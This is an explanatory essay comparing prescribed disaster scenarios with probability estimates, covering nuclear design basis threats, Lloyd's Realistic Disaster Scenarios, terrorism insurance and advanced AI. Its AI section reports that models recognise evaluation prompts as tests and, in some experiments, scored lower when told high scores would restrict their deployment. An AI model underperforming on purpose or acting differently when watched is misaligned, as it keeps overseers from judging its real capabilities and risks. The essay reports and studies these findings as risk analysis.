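# Prescribed disaster scenarios and probability estimates for deliberate catastrophes and advanced AI

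## The two methods, and why adversaries make the choice hard

Governments, insurers and companies use prescribed disaster scenarios and probability estimates to prepare for catastrophes. A prescribed scenario is a severe event that someone, usually a regulator, specifies in advance. The institution then works out the consequences, or rehearses its response, as if the event had happened. A probability estimate is a number for how likely an event is over a stated period, and it can come from past frequencies, a model or expert judgment. Choosing between the two is hardest for adversarial catastrophes, in which an agent deliberately causes large-scale harm and can adapt to the defences. Terrorist attacks are the standard example, but the category also includes large cyberattacks and would include some of the disasters that people fear from advanced AI.

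### One firm and three attacks

Take an invented firm that holds £150 million in reserve and faces three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Annual rate | Cost | Expected loss per year | Does £150m cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 10 | £20m | £2m | Yes |
| Medium | 1 in 100 | £100m | £1m | Yes |
| Large | 1 in 1,000 | £500m | £0.5m | No, £350m short |

Multiplying each cost by its rate and adding the results gives an expected annual loss of £3.5 million. In most years the firm loses nothing, and very occasionally it loses far more than that. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), a primer for the London insurance market, describes the average loss as the break-even price for a policy that an insurer could write a very large number of times. Underwriters charge more than that because real losses are concentrated in a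 few bad years.

The prescribed scenario needs less information because nobody has to say how likely an attack is. A regulator tells the firm to assume that the medium attack has happened, and the firm finds that it would have £50 million left. The regulator then prescribes the large attack, and the firm finds that it would go bust.

Now suppose nobody is sure how likely the large attack is. If its true rate is 1 in 100, it adds £5 million a year to the expected loss, for a total of £8 million. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, it adds £50,000, for a total of about £3.05 million. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone pricing insurance for this firm, but it does not change the pass and fail results.

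The drawback of this robustness is that somebody had to pick the £500 million figure, and the firm would have passed if the regulator had picked £140 million. The failed test also doesn't settle whether the firm should raise another £350 million. Raising it might be prudent if the scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, but at 1 in 10,000 the firm would probably never use the money.

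The US Treasury, which shares the cost of large terrorism losses with private insurers, runs a real version of this calculation. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that terrorism has produced too few claims for insurers to price it from claims data, as they normally would. So the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack, with its location, casualties and property damage, and has all but the small insurers report what they would owe. The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey, with losses of about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined physical and cyber strikes on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with losses of about $14.6 billion, most of them from the cyber strikes. The federal share rose from roughly $0.3 billion to $4.8 billion. These estimates are useful to a finance ministry even if it has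 no view on whether anyone will attack Ashburn. But the tenfold difference between the two years' losses shows how much the estimates depend on the choices of whoever writes the scenario.

### Return periods and the curve of losses

People who estimate probabilities rarely stop at the expected loss. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) broke a risk analysis into three questions about what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the whole list of answers. They thought the common formula "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, if the large attack on the invented firm had a rate of 1 in 250, its expected loss would be £2 million a year, the same as the small attack's. Yet the large attack would destroy the firm, which can pay for the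 small one out of reserves.

They recommended a curve of losses against likelihood, which insurers call an exceedance probability curve. Each point on the firm's curve shows the yearly rate of losses of at least a given size, found by adding the rates of all scenarios that bad or worse. The rate is 0.1% a year for losses of £500 million or more, 1.1% for £100 million or more, and 11.1% for £20 million or more. Plotted, these points form a staircase, which smooths into a curve with enough scenarios.

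The return period is another way to read the same curve. It is the average time between events at least as severe as a given one, so a firm has a 0.4% chance in any year of meeting or exceeding its 1-in-250-year loss. These events don't occur at regular intervals, and one with a 100-year return period has about a 37% chance of not happening in a given century. The return period also refers to one peril in one region, so a 1-in-100-year event happens somewhere much more often than once a century. The Lloyd's Market Association compares the world's insured perils to hundred-sided dice. If ten are thrown together, at least one will show 100 in about one throw in ten. Return-period losses also cannot be added together. In the association's worked example, the 100-year loss is about 11,000 for Californian earthquakes and 12,500 for US hurricanes, but 13,500 for the two combined, because the worst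 earthquake and the worst hurricane seldom occur in the same year.

A regulator can use the curve to set the size of the test, for instance by requiring the firm to survive its 1-in-250-year loss. With the original rates, that loss is £100 million and the firm passes. If the large attack has a rate of 1 in 100 instead, the loss is £500 million and the firm fails with the same reserve. The result is independent of the estimated rates only when the regulator fixes the event itself.

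Modellers know that the far end of the curve is its weakest part. The Lloyd's primer warns that some models will produce a figure for a one-in-a-million-year loss, but that nobody should put much confidence in it. It says the only sensible answer to a question about the worst case is "total loss".

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The firm's three rates would have to be based on different kinds of evidence. A company that has suffered three small attacks in thirty years can defend "1 in 10" by counting them. No company has a thousand years of records, so "1 in 1,000" must be based on something other than a count.

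Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, and anyone can measure it, at least in principle. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what they know. To give such numbers a fixed meaning, they used a lottery basket with coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or less, and that confidence is defined as 0.632. A person who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is claiming the same confidence in the horse as in drawing one of those coupons, even though the race will happen only once.

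So a lack of data does not rule out using probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick went further, arguing that when there is too little data, probabilities are all there is to use. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes how analysts in practice break a rare event into parts that somebody knows something about, then multiply the probabilities. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Suppose the firm's security staff believe that intruders will get deep into its network once in 20 years, and that the backups would then fail one time in 50. The chance of both happening is then about 1 in 1,000 per year.

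The weak point is the phrase "given the first". One time in 50 may be a fair estimate for backups that fail by accident, but an intruder who sets out to destroy them might succeed half the time, which would make the combined probability 1 in 40.

### Why attacks resist frequencies

That last step is one example of a general difficulty. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, gives the main reasons why such risks are hard to quantify: past cases are rare, the actors' intentions and capabilities are hard to assess, and intelligent adversaries adapt.

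Rarity alone makes the rate of large attacks hard to estimate. Suppose the firm has gone thirty years without one. The chance of that is 74% if the true rate is 1 in 100 a year, and 99.7% if it is 1 in 10,000. The thirty-year record therefore does little to distinguish between two rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Secrecy is a separate problem. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is relative to what the observer knows, using the example of a man in Los Angeles who reached into his mailbox after some people had put a rattlesnake in it. Beforehand, he would have said that reaching in wasn't risky, as he had done it every morning without harm. The people who planted the snake would have given a much higher estimate of the risk. In a deliberate attack, the attacker knows the most about the risk and has every reason to keep the target ignorant.

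Attackers, unlike hurricanes, can also adapt to defenses. If the firm spends heavily on blocking the medium attack, its attackers may switch to the large one, and the old rates, even if they were right, would no longer apply. Attackers also have a reason to look for whatever the analysts left off the list. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with incomplete lists by adding a category, "other", with its own probability. That is sound bookkeeping, but it is hard to say what evidence should set the probability when someone is deliberately searching that category for an attack.

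Risk analysis can still be useful against attackers. Paté-Cornell models both sides' knowledge, preferences and moves as a game. The National Academies panel doubted overall estimates but found the analysis valuable for smaller comparisons, such as those used to decide which facilities to inspect and how often. From 2002 to 2023, specialists argued over which decisions require a probability for an intelligent attacker's actions.

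### Three things called a stress test

"Stress test" is a loose term, and people use it for at least three activities that all begin with a prescribed scenario.

A financial test, like the one the invented firm took, checks whether the money would last. Supervisors of banks and insurers run the best-known ones. Pantos (2025) reviews British practice in *Feeling Stressed?* and describes the scenarios as hypothetical and "severe but plausible", not as forecasts. British regulators run separate series of tests for banks and for insurers, and a third, exploratory series that has covered climate, liquidity, cyber incidents and the financial system as a whole.

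In the cyber case, a firm could comfortably pass the test of finances and still be offline for a month, because having £150 million in the bank would not let it process payments while its computers were locked. A test of operations checks whether the firm can keep an important service running, or restore it in time, with the staff, suppliers and backups it actually has.

An exercise is a rehearsal in which directors are told, for example, that the systems went down at nine o'clock, and have to decide whom to call, what to shut off and what to tell customers. It can reveal that two people each thought the other had the authority to disconnect the network, which no balance sheet would show. Exercises are also harder to score, because a good performance may depend partly on who happened to be in the room.

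AI developers have added a further meaning of "stress test". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "misuse stress tests" for attempts by a red team, a group playing the attacker, to get past a model's safeguards. These tests don't show whether the company, or anyone else, could cope if the safeguards failed.

### Misuse, loss of control and the AI system as adversary

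Two kinds of AI disaster matter most when comparing the methods. Misuse means people using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by attacking a power grid. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it.

Misuse of AI fits the older pattern well. The adversary is still a person or group, now with a new tool, and the same problems of rarity, secrecy and adaptation apply. Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists alongside other definitions, describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could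 include a brief failure involving a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on systems that actively undermine control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes people passively ceding it. A probability estimate for loss of control is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which definition it uses.

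Shah and colleagues sort AI risks partly by who has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI system itself is, and in a mistake nobody is. They would guard against a misaligned system much as a company guards against an untrusted employee, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. But they count a system as misaligned if it causes harm "knowingly" in a very broad sense that includes a bias picked up in training, so it need not have a plan as a human conspirator would.

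Advanced AI most resembles a human adversary in its potential for concealment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. The rate of bad behaviour in tests may therefore understate the rate in actual use.

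In other respects, an AI system is much easier to study than a terrorist cell. Its developer can run the same model thousands of times, vary the circumstances, and withhold its permissions. Repeated runs yield true frequencies, but only for a particular behaviour in a particular laboratory setting. Estimating the probability of a real-world catastrophe from those frequencies still requires judgment, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes the assessment of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

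Some routes to loss of control involve no adversary. People might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or gradually hand over economic and political influence, without any system resisting them. Guarding against an untrusted insider would do little to prevent this. A gradual handover is also hard to write as a scenario, because an exercise has to start with an event and there may not be a distinct one.

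## 1950s to 1990s: nuclear regulators estimate accidents but prescribe the attacker

Nuclear regulators eventually estimated the probability of accidents but prescribed the attacker that a plant had to defeat. At first they prescribed the accidents too. In the 1950s nobody had run power reactors for long enough to know how often they would fail, so the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged a proposed site by one very bad event, the "maximum credible accident".

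The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, defines this as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to the most radiation, among those that seem credible during the plant's lifetime. Regulators generally assumed that much of the reactor's core had melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed building around it. They calculated how much would leak out and compared the dose to people outside with a limit of 25 rem, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in 80 years. They also assumed that the containment would hold. A meltdown with a broken containment would be far worse, but regulators did not consider it credible and left it out of the calculation.

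The design basis accident is a more general version of the same idea. It is a specified failure, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. A plant can have several.

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, attacked the word "credible" in 1967. He argued that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. An "incredible" accident may need only a few ordinary faults at once, such as a stuck valve, a faulty gauge and a pump that is out for repair. The clean break of a thick steel pipe, which everyone called credible, might be much rarer. Yet designers had to guard fully against the second and could ignore the first. (The same objection applies to "plausible", the word that later regulators preferred.)

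Farmer wanted a graph instead, with the size of a radioactive release on one axis and its yearly frequency on the other. A limit line on the graph would require larger releases to be rarer. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that stayed within Farmer's limit, and suggested that it would be negligible. But to show that a reactor met the limit, someone had to estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened.

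### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do this for American reactors. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up. No commercial plant had suffered a major meltdown, but many pumps and valves had failed. The work took three years and cost $3 million. The final report, usually known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975.

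One of its main tools was the event tree, which starts with a single fault and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), the study's appendix on the method, develops trees for a loss of cooling water. In a much smaller example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and if the core melts, the containment fails one time in ten.

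| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Meltdown, small release | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Meltdown, large release | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each rate is the product of the numbers along its branch.

The "one time in 100" comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from a failed system to the component failures that could have caused it. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 100. Now suppose both run off one power supply, which fails one time in 20. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about 6 in 100, so an analyst who overlooks the shared supply will underestimate the rate of large releases by a factor of about six.

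WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says some AEC officials had wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. WASH-1400's executive summary presented the very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

After fierce criticism of Rasmussen's study, the NRC set up a seven-member review under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) approved of the study's method but found it too confident in its estimates. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the reviewers had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but were sure it had "greatly understated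 the uncertainty". Researchers for the electric utilities later cited operating records to argue that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. The NRC accepted that the study's peer review had been inadequate and withdrew any past endorsement of its executive summary.

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and the public received little radiation. Farmer had worried about this sort of accident, a run of ordinary faults, whereas designers had concentrated on the break of a large pipe. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as bigger sources of risk.

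The Three Mile Island accident was evidence against the study's estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 years per reactor. With about 70 American reactors running, that rate implies a meltdown roughly every 290 years, and this one came within four years of the report. But one accident is not enough to establish a rate, and Rasmussen's team had modelled only two plants, both of a different design from Three Mile Island. The accident's main effect was to restore the method's reputation. An NRC booklet calls WASH-1400 a "watershed event" for risk assessment in the industry, and in 1995 the commission adopted a formal policy of using probabilities more widely in its regulation, while keeping the design basis accidents in force.

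### A prescribed attacker

Event trees have the same problem with sabotage as the invented firm's estimate for its backups, because someone who breaks the pipe on purpose will probably attack the pumps too. In a 1976 talk on protecting nuclear materials, Rasmussen noted that the threat lacked statistical properties the method relies on, such as randomness.

So the NRC continued to prescribe the attacker. Since 1979, its regulations have included a "design basis threat", which the NRC describes as the attributes of the adversaries a plant must be able to defend against. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that these attributes include the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. Plants receive the details in confidence. The public version omits the number of attackers, and for years it referred only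 to "several persons".

The NRC does not require plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States". This exemption dates from 1967, and officials said they wrote it with a Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. The commission changes the prescribed attacker when real attackers do something new. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and an incident the same year in which an intruder drove into a nuclear site.

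Since 1991 the NRC has tested plants with mock assaults, called force-on-force exercises. A team of pretend attackers tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would cause a radioactive release. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), a critical history by a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that 57 of the 68 plants had gone through the exercise by 1998, and that 27 of those had failed to stop the attackers even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand.

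### Risk, given an attack

Security engineers also have a formula that includes the chance of an attack. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, gives it as

R = P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − P<sub>E</sub>) × C

where P<sub>A</sub> is the likelihood of an attack, P<sub>E</sub> the effectiveness of the protection and C the consequence if the attack succeeds. Suppose that successful sabotage of a plant would cost $10 billion, and that its guards would stop the prescribed attackers 90% of the time. If an attack comes once in 1,000 years, the risk is 1/1,000 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 million a year.

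Because nobody can defend an estimate such as "once in 1,000 years", analysts often set P<sub>A</sub> to 1. The result, $1 billion, is the conditional risk, meaning the expected loss if an attack happens. This is enough to compare improvements at one plant. Better barriers that raise effectiveness to 95% would cut the conditional risk to $500 million, while changes that limit the damage to $6 billion would cut it to $600 million. If the two cost the same and neither affects how often attackers come, the barriers are the better choice at any rate of attack.

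But the formula can no longer show whether the barriers are worth buying. Suppose they cost $5 million a year. If attacks come once in 50 years, the barriers save an average of $10 million a year, but if attacks come once in 1,000 years, they save only $500,000. The formula can also rank sites wrongly. A fuel store with a conditional risk of $200 million looks five times safer than the reactor, but it carries twice the risk if attackers are ten times as likely to choose it.

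*Application of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, a conference paper, reports that people at the Department of Energy's facilities have often discussed using a low value for P<sub>A</sub>, the probability of attack, partly because attacks on American nuclear sites have been so rare and partly to save money. The paper argues that attacks are rare because protection deters them, not because terrorists lack interest. If so, a manager who cuts the guards because attacks have been rare could make them more likely. Setting P<sub>A</sub> to 1 avoids this mistake, but it also gives a plant no credit for deterrence, which may be the most valuable thing its guards provide.

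### After September 2001

In April 2003, the NRC revised the prescribed threat to include more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. *Design Basis Threat* (2007) put these changes into the NRC's general regulations and added waterborne bombs and cyber attacks.

Some members of the public wanted the number of attackers to match the 19 hijackers of September 11. NRC staff had instead compared the sizes of terrorist groups across hundreds of past attacks, including a few very large ones. They used these frequencies only to estimate what an attack would look like if one occurred. The commission said it did not intend a "worst case", because people can always imagine a larger attack. It left out attacks from the air because stopping them would take military weapons, but it ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage.

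GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined", but also that the threat had shrunk between the draft and the final version. NRC staff sent their draft to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, which objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. The institute estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The staff cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped a number of the weapons. The commissioners then removed two more, although one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the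 watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), called the industry's influence inappropriate.

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. In the 2007 rule, the commission denied that it had defined the threat by cost, and agreed that the law forbids it to weigh economic factors when deciding what protection is adequate. Its standard was the largest adversary a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

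That answer is not entirely satisfying, because what a private force can reasonably do depends on what its owner will pay for, and the commission had no written criteria for separating the two. GAO asked for some, but officials objected that detailed ones would reduce the commissioners' discretion. One commissioner told GAO that he had favoured including a weapon because he thought the defence against it was affordable. The Department of Energy, using similar intelligence for comparable sites, kept in its own prescribed threat weapons that the NRC left out. The prescribed attacker clearly reflected a judgment about the defenders as well as the terrorists, though none of this proves that cost was the deciding factor.

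### The rule in 2026

The regulation in force in July 2026, published online as eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, still describes well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed". They may attack in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The regulation also still includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, and the number of attackers remains secret.

*Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published by the NRC in June, proposes changing what counts as defeating the prescribed attackers. Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", which the commission considers equivalent. They would have to keep any release below a radiation dose limit, rather than specifically prevent serious core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. For most reactors, the limit is the same 25 rem used to judge accidents. A plant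 that could show that the prescribed attackers could not cause a release above the limit, even with no guards or operators responding, would be exempt from most of the physical security rules. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

Lyman objects that terrorists could cause a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island that would not count as sabotage, because the public's dose would stay within the limit. The NRC replies that existing reactors would meet the new aim by continuing to prevent core damage. The old argument about cost has also returned. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the rule's "clear objective" is to save owners money, while the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule focuses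 on "credible risks".

The NRC has also made a final decision to change the mock attacks. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will run their own exercises after 2028, while the NRC observes and still chooses the target. The NRC will no longer label the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argues that the exercises will be more realistic because plants know their own sites, and that both sides will learn more if they worry less about winning. He may be right, but much of the benefit of prescribing an attacker was that plants clearly passed or failed, and according to Lyman, 5 to 10% still fail each year.

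The security proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) that month described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that prompted both.

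## From the mid-1990s: insurers must price disasters chosen for them

Lloyd's of London began prescribing disaster scenarios for insurers in the mid-1990s, and the US Treasury has set them for terrorism insurers since 2017. Unlike a nuclear plant's guards, who might stop the prescribed attackers, an insurer can only pay for the damage afterwards. Its scenarios therefore test whether it has promised more than it can afford.

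Lloyd's is a marketplace, not a company. Its insurers are syndicates, groups of investors who put up capital and share the profits and losses. If a syndicate's investors cannot pay its claims, a central fund financed by the whole market can cover the shortfall, so each syndicate has reason to care how much risk the others take.

Three disasters led Lloyd's to introduce Realistic Disaster Scenarios, a list of hypothetical events for which every syndicate has to estimate its losses. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lloyd's syndicates had sold each other so much reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, that parts of the same loss came back to some of them several times. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in 1994, and each cost insurers more than $10 billion. The 2004 list still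 reflected all three disasters, with the loss of a major North Sea complex and an "Andrew" hurricane in the immediate aftermath of a "Northridge" earthquake.

A common list also lets Lloyd's see what the whole market could lose at once, because it can add up the syndicates' losses from the same hurricane. Lloyd's cannot simply add up their return-period losses, which may come from different disasters.

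### From insured value to final net loss

Lloyd's *April 2004 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004), an instruction pack written to make syndicates' returns more consistent, sets out the calculation. A syndicate first finds the insured value of everything it covers inside the event's "footprint", the area the disaster affects. It then adjusts for its share of each policy and the policy's terms to get the "aggregate", the most it could lose if the event destroyed everything there.

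The syndicate then estimates the actual damage, which gives the gross loss, and subtracts what reinsurers would pay to get the net loss. Reinsurers usually charge a further premium to restore cover that a disaster has used up, so the syndicate adjusts for these premiums to get its final net loss. In 2004 it also had to name the reinsurers behind at least 90% of the expected recoveries and forecast its cash flow by quarter, because a solvent syndicate can still run short of cash while it waits for reinsurers to pay.

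The scenario specifies the event but not the exact damage, so the syndicate reports the average of the possible outcomes. Lloyd's worked examples show how much this step can affect the result. For example, a building is insured for 100 in an area where the event does 10% damage on average, and the policy pays up to 30 after the owner covers the first 20.

| Assumption about the damage | Syndicate's expected loss |
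|---|---|
| The building suffers exactly 10 | 0 |
| It is either destroyed or untouched | 3 |
| Damage can take any value up to 100, with larger losses less likely | 3.9 |

In the first row the damage never reaches 20, so the policy pays nothing. In the second, the building has a 10% chance of total destruction, in which case the policy pays its full 30. The third uses a formula that Lloyd's calls the "spike" method. All three assume the same disaster and the same average damage. So even when Lloyd's prescribes the event, an insurer still needs probabilities to work out what it would cost.

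### A bomb in Manhattan

Lloyd's January 2026 specification has twenty compulsory scenarios. Its public summary, *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, shows that most are storms, earthquakes and floods, and the rest are terrorism and cyber events. Syndicates must also report specialist scenarios, such as a collision between airliners, if their losses would exceed a threshold. Each syndicate must design two more scenarios of its own, covering large potential losses that the others miss.

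One of the terrorism scenarios is a two-tonne bomb in Manhattan. It destroys all the property in an inner zone, 25% of the value in a middle zone and 10% in an outer one. Suppose a syndicate insures $50 million of property in the inner zone, $80 million in the middle and $100 million in the outer.

| Zone | Insured property | Damage | Gross loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | $50m | 100% | $50m |
| Middle | $80m | 25% | $20m |
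| Outer | $100m | 10% | $10m |
| Total | $230m | | $80m |

Reinsurers pay $50 million of this, which leaves a net loss of $30 million.

Lloyd's compares both figures with the syndicate's capital requirement plus its forecast profit. According to Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), no scenario's gross loss should exceed 80% of that sum, and no final net loss should exceed 30%. If capital plus profit comes to $120 million, the limits are $96 million and $36 million, and the syndicate is within both.

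The two limits guard against different failures. A syndicate could meet the net limit by insuring half of Manhattan and reinsuring nearly all of it, but it would depend almost entirely on its reinsurers. Even in this example, if a reinsurer that owed $7 million failed to pay, the net loss would rise to $37 million, which is above the limit.

The result also depends heavily on where the bomb goes off. If it went off on a different street, with the $100 million of property in the inner zone and the $50 million in the outer, the gross loss would be $125 million and the syndicate would fail. Lloyd's has to fix the location to add up the market's losses, but a syndicate that knows the location can keep its exposure low there and insure as much as it likes a mile away.

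The two scenarios that syndicates devise themselves partly address this problem. Syndicates with their own capital models are exempt from the 80% and 30% limits for these scenarios, so they have one less reason to choose mild ones. For its 2027 planning round, Lloyd's has also started asking for a written description of each. The airliner collision scenario addresses the problem differently. Each syndicate must assume that the crash involves the two airlines to which it has the highest exposure, which is closer to what an enemy who knew its exposures would choose.

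### How large should the scenario be?

The attacks of September 2001 produced claims on several kinds of insurance at once, including property, aviation and workers' compensation, which covers employees hurt or killed at work. Liability claims made up 12% of the losses, according to an industry estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office. An insurer with a sensible limit for each department could therefore still have taken on too much risk in total. By 2004 terrorism was one of seven scenarios that Lloyd's required every syndicate to complete, however small its exposure, and Lloyd's told syndicates to consider all their lines of business.

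In 2005 Lloyd's asked syndicates to consider a storm in the Gulf of Mexico that would cost the insurance industry $60 billion. Julian James, then Lloyd's director of worldwide markets, recalled in a speech reported by Insurance Journal that a number of people had said "that would never happen". Hurricane Katrina then came close to that scenario. Three of the ten worst hurricanes in US history struck that year, and catastrophes cost insurers a record $83 billion.

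For 2006, Lloyd's raised the loss in two key scenarios, including the Florida windstorm, from $70 billion to $100 billion, as Insurance Post's *Lloyd's to raise upper limit* reported. James wondered whether even $100 billion was conservative enough.

Katrina is good evidence for prescribing scenarios, since Lloyd's had made its syndicates work through something similar when many of them thought it far-fetched. But the increase to $100 billion came only after the losses. A regulator can check the size of a hurricane scenario against a long record of storms, but there is no comparable record for a bomb in Manhattan, so the size of that scenario is much more a matter of choice.

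The market has some say in these choices, as the nuclear industry did in the size of the vehicle bomb prescribed for it. Lloyd's changed the airliner collision scenario after feedback from the market, to make it "more plausible and appropriate", according to its *2026 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2025). It removed fixed caps on the liability losses and told syndicates to state their own assumptions. That could make the scenario harsher or milder, depending on the syndicate. It also makes the results harder to compare, a problem Lloyd's was trying to fix in 2004.

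Lloyd's is still adding scenarios to the list. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026), a note of a January meeting, describes work on a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop".

### The model beside the scenarios

Lloyd's also asks for probabilities, at least for natural disasters. Syndicates send it the output of catastrophe models, which simulate many possible years of storms and earthquakes. Lloyd's combines these outputs into the Lloyd's Catastrophe Model, which estimates the whole market's losses at different return periods. It uses the results to help calculate how much capital it needs.

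Unlike the scenarios, the model includes thousands of events beyond the prescribed ones and gives each a frequency, so Lloyd's can tell whether a syndicate would suffer a bad loss once in 30 years or once in 500. The scenarios are a check on the model. If the model implies that a syndicate would lose very little from a storm through Miami, someone can look up what the syndicate insures there.

Lloyd's also guards against errors in the models. A syndicate with its own capital model must keep its 1-in-500-year claims, after reinsurance, to at most 135% of its 1-in-200-year claims. This limit catches syndicates whose losses would rise sharply just beyond the 1-in-200 level. Syndicates must also report what would happen if losses from US windstorms were higher than expected, and if losses from their next most important natural peril were 25% higher.

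The Lloyd's Catastrophe Model doesn't cover terrorism or cyber attacks. A syndicate may include them in its own capital model, but it often has to build that part from scenarios and decide how likely each one is. Lloyd's does make some remarks on likelihood in its cyber scenarios. It has begun to collect syndicates' 1-in-200-year losses from such "non-natural" catastrophes, and from 2027 will use them to help decide how sophisticated each syndicate's risk management needs to be. Until now it has used premium income for this. The new figures may well be unreliable, but they don't have to be very accurate to show which syndicates need the closest attention.

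Lloyd's also applies a cruder control to war and to nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological risks. With a few exceptions, syndicates need advance permission to insure them, and must report how much they expect to have at stake in each of a set of countries and regions.

### The Treasury's data call

After the 2001 attacks disrupted the insurance market, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires American insurers in certain commercial lines to offer terrorism cover. In return, the government shares the largest losses.

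The government shares insurers' losses from officially certified terrorism once the industry's total passes $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. An insurer with $500 million in eligible premiums and $300 million in losses would pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $200 million, for a total of $140 million. The government would pay the other $160 million. For losses of the size in recent scenarios, the Treasury would later collect surcharges from all commercial policyholders equal to 140% of what it had paid.

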